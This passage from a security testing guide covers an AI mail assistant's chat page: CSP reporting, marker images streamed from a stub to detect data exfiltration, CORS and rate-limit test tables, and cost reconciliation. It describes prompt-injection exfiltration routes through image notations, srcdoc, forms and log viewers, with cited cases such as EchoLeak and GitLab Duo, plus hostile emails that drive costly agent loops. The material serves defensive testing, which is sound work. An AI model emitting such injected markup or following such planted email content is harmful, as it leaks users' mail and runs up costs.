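    "blockedURL": "https://markers.example/reference.png",
    "effectiveDirective": "img-src",
    "disposition": "report",
    "documentURL": "https://app.assistant.example/chat"
  }
}
```

Here the page requested an image that img-src does not permit. The disposition "report" means the browser allowed the request, even though the field is named blockedURL. A disposition of "enforce" would mean the browser blocked it.

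If a collector receives no reports, the page may be complying with the policy, or reporting may be broken. *Reporting API (Reporting-Endpoints)*, from specification.website, therefore recommends causing a violation on purpose and checking that the report arrives. A collector on another origin also has to respond to a CORS preflight request, which is one reason the assistant's collector is on the app's own origin.

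The other reason is privacy. A browser test in Mozilla's source code checks that the address in the report keeps the image's path and omits only a username and password. If an image address contains private data, the policy keeps the data from the attacker, but the browser then sends it to the collector. A company that uses an outside reporting service would pass pieces of its users' mail to that service. The assistant's live collector deletes everything except the host and the directive as each report arrives.

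The team runs the new policy in report-only mode until staff have used every feature, and corrects the page or the policy for each report. An older policy can stay in force meanwhile, because a server may send both headers. The team then changes the header's name to enforce the new policy. This step is easy to forget, so PortSwigger's testing tool, Burp, flags any policy still in report-only mode.

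### Marker images

To test whether model output can trigger an outside request, the tester adds marker images to the output. These are ordinary images hosted on a domain the team owns (here the invented markers.example), and each file name identifies the notation being tested. If a file name appears in that server's log, the corresponding notation triggered a request.

The tests use a stub to supply the markers because it sends exactly the same text every time and costs nothing per token. A model asked to write the markers might refuse, and a refusal looks the same as a safe page. If the model refuses 95 times out of 100, 95 tests pass without testing the page. The model may also change an unusual notation to a common one, and next month's model may behave differently. The team keeps a few tests with the real model to confirm that its answers pass through the same code.

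The security company Escape reported in August 2026 that whether an injected script runs can depend heavily on how it is written. It had found the same flaw in the chat pages of two unrelated companies, both of which turned raw HTML in the model's Markdown into page elements without a sanitiser. The software checked addresses, but only in a fixed list of attributes that hold them. The list left out srcdoc, which holds HTML, so a script placed there would run. Both applications had passed their existing checks.

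The markers therefore need to cover every Markdown notation for images, including the one that Microsoft's filter missed in EchoLeak, and every HTML attribute that can hold an address, a style rule or a page. Extensions for maths, diagrams and code highlighting need their own markers because each produces its own HTML.

The timing of a marker matters as much as its notation. Legit Security's *Remote prompt injection in GitLab Duo* describes a coding assistant that turned its answer into HTML line by line, before the full answer had arrived, and SearchLeak depended on similar timing. The stub therefore sends each marker one character at a time, then pauses for ten seconds before ending the answer. The tester reads the log during the pause and again after the answer ends.

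The assistant has two defences against images, the parser that drops them and the img-src directive. With both switched on, either one can hide a fault in the other, so the plan tests them separately:

| Action | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Stream all markers with the parser's image rule and the policy both off | Every notation the page supports appears in the log | The test is faulty, and later passes prove nothing |
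| Turn on the parser's rule, with the policy in report-only mode | No requests and no reports | The parser misses that notation, or acts too late |
| Turn the rule off and enforce the policy | No requests, but a report for each supported notation | The policy is wrong or missing, or reports don't arrive |
| Turn both on and open the same answers in every other screen that shows them | No requests | That screen lacks the parser's rule and the policy |
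| Stream a script that only changes the page's title | The title stays the same | The sanitiser and the nonce have both failed |
| Load the page from two accounts and compare nonces | They differ | The nonce is fixed, or a cache stores the page |
| Stream a form and an automatic redirect, each aimed at markers.example | The form sends nothing, and the page stays where it is | form-action is missing, or the sanitiser leaves redirects in |

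The fourth test is the easiest to skip. PromptArmor describes a case where an app blocked an image in an answer, but the answer leaked the user's data when somebody opened it in a log viewer. A thumbs-down button can send an answer to such a log. At assistant.example, a person reviews accounts after 20 refusals and reads text that may come from an attacker, so the review page needs the markers too.

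The form test should also include a form that submits to the app itself. *Password theft via HTML injection under a strict CSP* (Positive Technologies, 2026) describes a login page whose policy blocked scripts, images and outside requests. An attacker could still inject a form, which the browser's password manager filled in. Submitting the form put the password into the site's own address, and it then leaked through the Referer header, which contains the address of the page a request came from. The assistant's form-action 'none' stops this on the chat page. The login page has to allow its own form, so the team keeps all model output off that page.

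### Origins, cookies and side effects

A command-line program can send any Origin header, so it is a quick way to test the API's CORS rules. In each request, the tester tells the assistant to put a new label on a test message. The tester then checks the response headers and looks in the mailbox for the label.

| Request | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| https://app.assistant.example, with cookie | The headers permit that origin and credentials, and the label appears | Real users can't use the service |
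| The same origin, without cookie | Status 401, no label | The API relies on CORS as a login check |
| https://letters.example, with and without cookie | Status 403, no Access-Control-Allow-Origin, no label | With the header, a hostile site may read mail; with the label, it can forge requests |
| Look-alikes: fakeassistant.example, app-assistant.example, and the app's name over plain http | The same | The server matches part of the origin or a loose pattern |
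| null | The same | Any site can get in through a sandboxed frame |
| http://localhost:3000 | The same | Any local server's page can use the login |
| No Origin header | Status 403, no label | The forgery check accepts requests of unknown origin |

The localhost row matters because developers often allow localhost during testing. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an October 2026 notice about Vikunja, a task manager that by default trusted pages from every port on the user's own machine and let them send requests with the user's login.

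A CORS test can pass even when the API returns the data. If the tester requests a saved conversation with GET, a valid cookie and the origin letters.example, the API returns status 200 and the full text. The test still passes as long as the response has no Access-Control-Allow-Origin header, because the browser, not the API, withholds the text from pages on that origin.

The same program attaches any cookie it is given, so it can't test SameSite. The tester instead puts one page on a second domain and another on blog.assistant.example, and sends the request from each in a real browser. The server's log should show that the request from the second domain arrived without the cookie. The blog's request should arrive with the cookie and still get status 403.

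These tests cover only the origins that somebody thought to try. In *Exploiting trust*, 0xbdb suggests using a discovery tool to collect all of a company's domains and subdomains, then sending each one as the origin. This can reveal an old partner or test server that the API still trusts.

### Bursts, loops and cancelled answers

The rate-limit tests use the stub, except for the test of a cancelled answer, which needs the real provider. Each test starts with a full bucket of 100,000 credits.

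| Action | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Send 20 questions at the same instant, each reserving 34,000 tokens | Two run; 18 get status 429 and a Retry-After of 2 | If more run, the check and the subtraction are separate steps |
| Send four short questions at once | Three run and one gets 429 | Each server keeps its own count |
| Send questions as fast as the limit allows for ten minutes | At most 700,000 tokens in total | The refill is too fast, or some calls skip the bucket |
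| Have the stub write without stopping | The answer ends at 4,000 tokens | The server doesn't send the output cap, or nothing enforces it |
| Close the tab after a few words | The provider's call ends promptly, and the user pays for the input and the words written | The company pays for text nobody reads |
| Give the agent a tool that always promises another page | At most 12 calls and 300,000 tokens, then a partial answer | Later calls in a loop escape the limits |
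| Set a 10-cent daily budget and keep asking | A refusal before spending passes 10 cents; the mailbox still opens | The budget counts too late, or locks users out of their mail |

The 700,000 tokens in the third row are the full bucket plus 600 seconds of refill at 1,000 tokens a second.

The bucket should also slow the looping agent. With the prompt and tool sizes used earlier, its 12 calls use 288,000 input tokens. The bucket supplies 100,000 at once, and the remaining 188,000 take 188 seconds to refill. If the loop finishes in one minute, the later calls are bypassing the bucket, even if the agent correctly stops after 12 calls.

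### Comparing the count with the bill

Limits on spending are only as good as the server's own count of tokens, so the team checks that count against the provider's. Suppose five test accounts each ask the real model 40 ordinary questions, using an API key that nothing else uses. At the invented prices used earlier ($2 per million tokens of input, $10 for output), the result is:

| | Assistant's count | Provider's bill | Difference |
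|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 10,000,000 | 10,600,000 | 600,000 |
| Output tokens | 200,000 | 260,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost | $22.00 | $23.80 | $1.80 |

The team matches individual calls and finds two causes. The provider's library had timed out on 60 calls, which averaged 10,000 input tokens each, and sent them again without the server detecting it. The provider charged for the input both times. The tester had also closed the tab during 20 answers. The server stopped counting tokens at that point but never cancelled the calls, so the model generated another 3,000 tokens for each.

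An attacker could make the error much larger than 8 percent by sending a 500-token prompt and closing the tab at once. The server would count a tenth of a cent, but the provider would bill 4.1 cents if the model wrote all 4,000 tokens. A $5 daily user budget would allow 5,000 of these prompts, which would cost the company $205.

The comparison should start with tokens, not money. Cheaper cached input can lower the bill enough to hide a counting error of this size.

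### Automating the search for mistakes

Reviewing a policy by hand is slow. As PortSwigger's *Blind trust* (Gareth Heyes, 11 November 2026) describes it, the reviewer reads the header, works out which directive applies, compares every permitted host with known ways to abuse it, and builds a demonstration. Typical mistakes are permitting a domain that hosts an old copy of AngularJS, a framework that can turn text in a page into running code, and wrongly expecting a directive to fall back to default-src. PortSwigger had made both mistakes on its own site. An outside researcher, whom PortSwigger paid $1,500, showed that the site's policy permitted Google scripts that let an attacker load AngularJS and, after PortSwigger fixed that, that the policy had no form-action directive.

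Heyes turned the routine into a skill for Burp AT, an AI agent that works inside Burp. A skill combines instructions with code, so the agent follows a method researchers wrote for the task instead of making one up. PortSwigger's *Skills* (2026) explains that skills stay within the agent's normal permissions. Hutchings points out in *Introducing Burp AT* (2026) that the agent's requests and the responses are on record, so a tester can repeat a finding without trusting the model's account of it.

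Such a tool would have little to check in the mail assistant's script-src, which permits no outside hosts. It could be far more useful for a policy like ChatGPT's, which allowed scripts from YouTube. But a search based on known techniques can miss a new one, and software can't easily find out whether a marketing agency still intends to renew a domain.

Many sites have a CSP that needs testing. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found one on 170,057 of 819,002 popular sites in June 2026, about 21 percent. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey gives 21.9 percent, up from 18.5 percent a year earlier.

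Report URI found 'unsafe-inline', which weakens a policy, in 46.8 percent of policies, while HTTP Archive found it in 92 percent. HTTP Archive's figure appears to cover only policies with a script-src directive, which many policies lack. The most common policies in its data only upgrade connections to HTTPS or restrict framing, so they don't limit scripts.

Both figures also include some sound policies, because browsers ignore 'unsafe-inline' for scripts when the same directive has a nonce. Report URI found nonces in 24.7 percent of policies. Even if all of those also contained 'unsafe-inline', at least 22 percent of all policies would have it without a nonce. Only 318 policies, or 0.2 percent, required Trusted Types, as the mail assistant's policy does.

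CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026* (2026) scored the browser security settings of 521,442 domains. The average score was 95.8 out of 100 for tidy configuration but 28.2 for actual protection. The scores depend on CentralCSP's own formula, and both CentralCSP and Report URI sell tools for this problem, but Report URI's explanation is convincing. Removing 'unsafe-inline' safely requires knowing every inline script on every page, and few teams have used report-only mode to find them.

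### After launch

The tests describe the service on one day. Afterwards the team watches the policy, the violation reports, spending and domain registrations.

A scheduled program fetches each page's policy every hour, blanks out the nonce and compares the rest with the approved version. Any new domain triggers an alert, and the developer who added it has to answer the four audit questions. Checking the live header also catches changes that a hosting company or proxy makes outside the team's code.

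Violation reports can reveal an attack in progress. Report URI's *CSP stops XSS2Shell* describes a flaw in WordPress's login page, fixed in August 2026, that could let an attacker run code on the server. A CSP could block the attack and report the attempt. At assistant.example, the parser should remove every outside image before the browser checks it against img-src, so even one img-src report is worth investigating. Some reports will come from browser extensions, and others may be fake, since anyone can send one to the collector. The collector therefore has its own rate limit.

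The team tracks the cost of each question as well as each user's total spending. A hostile email that causes loops raises the cost per question from about 11 cents towards a dollar, while the number of questions stays normal. If the same message turns up in several expensive questions, it is probably the cause. Every day, the team also repeats the comparison with the provider's bill.

Domain registrations need a separate check, because browsers report only what a policy forbids. The Hacker News' *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (2026) describes a campaign on compromised online shops that showed visitors a fake verification screen. CSP alerts exposed the campaign, but a site whose policy still permitted the re-registered domain would have received no alerts about requests to it. The team checks the expiry date of every domain in its policies weekly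 and raises an alarm 60 days before a registration expires. The shortest list in those policies still includes assistant-previews.example. If that registration lapsed, the next owner could display pages inside the assistant.
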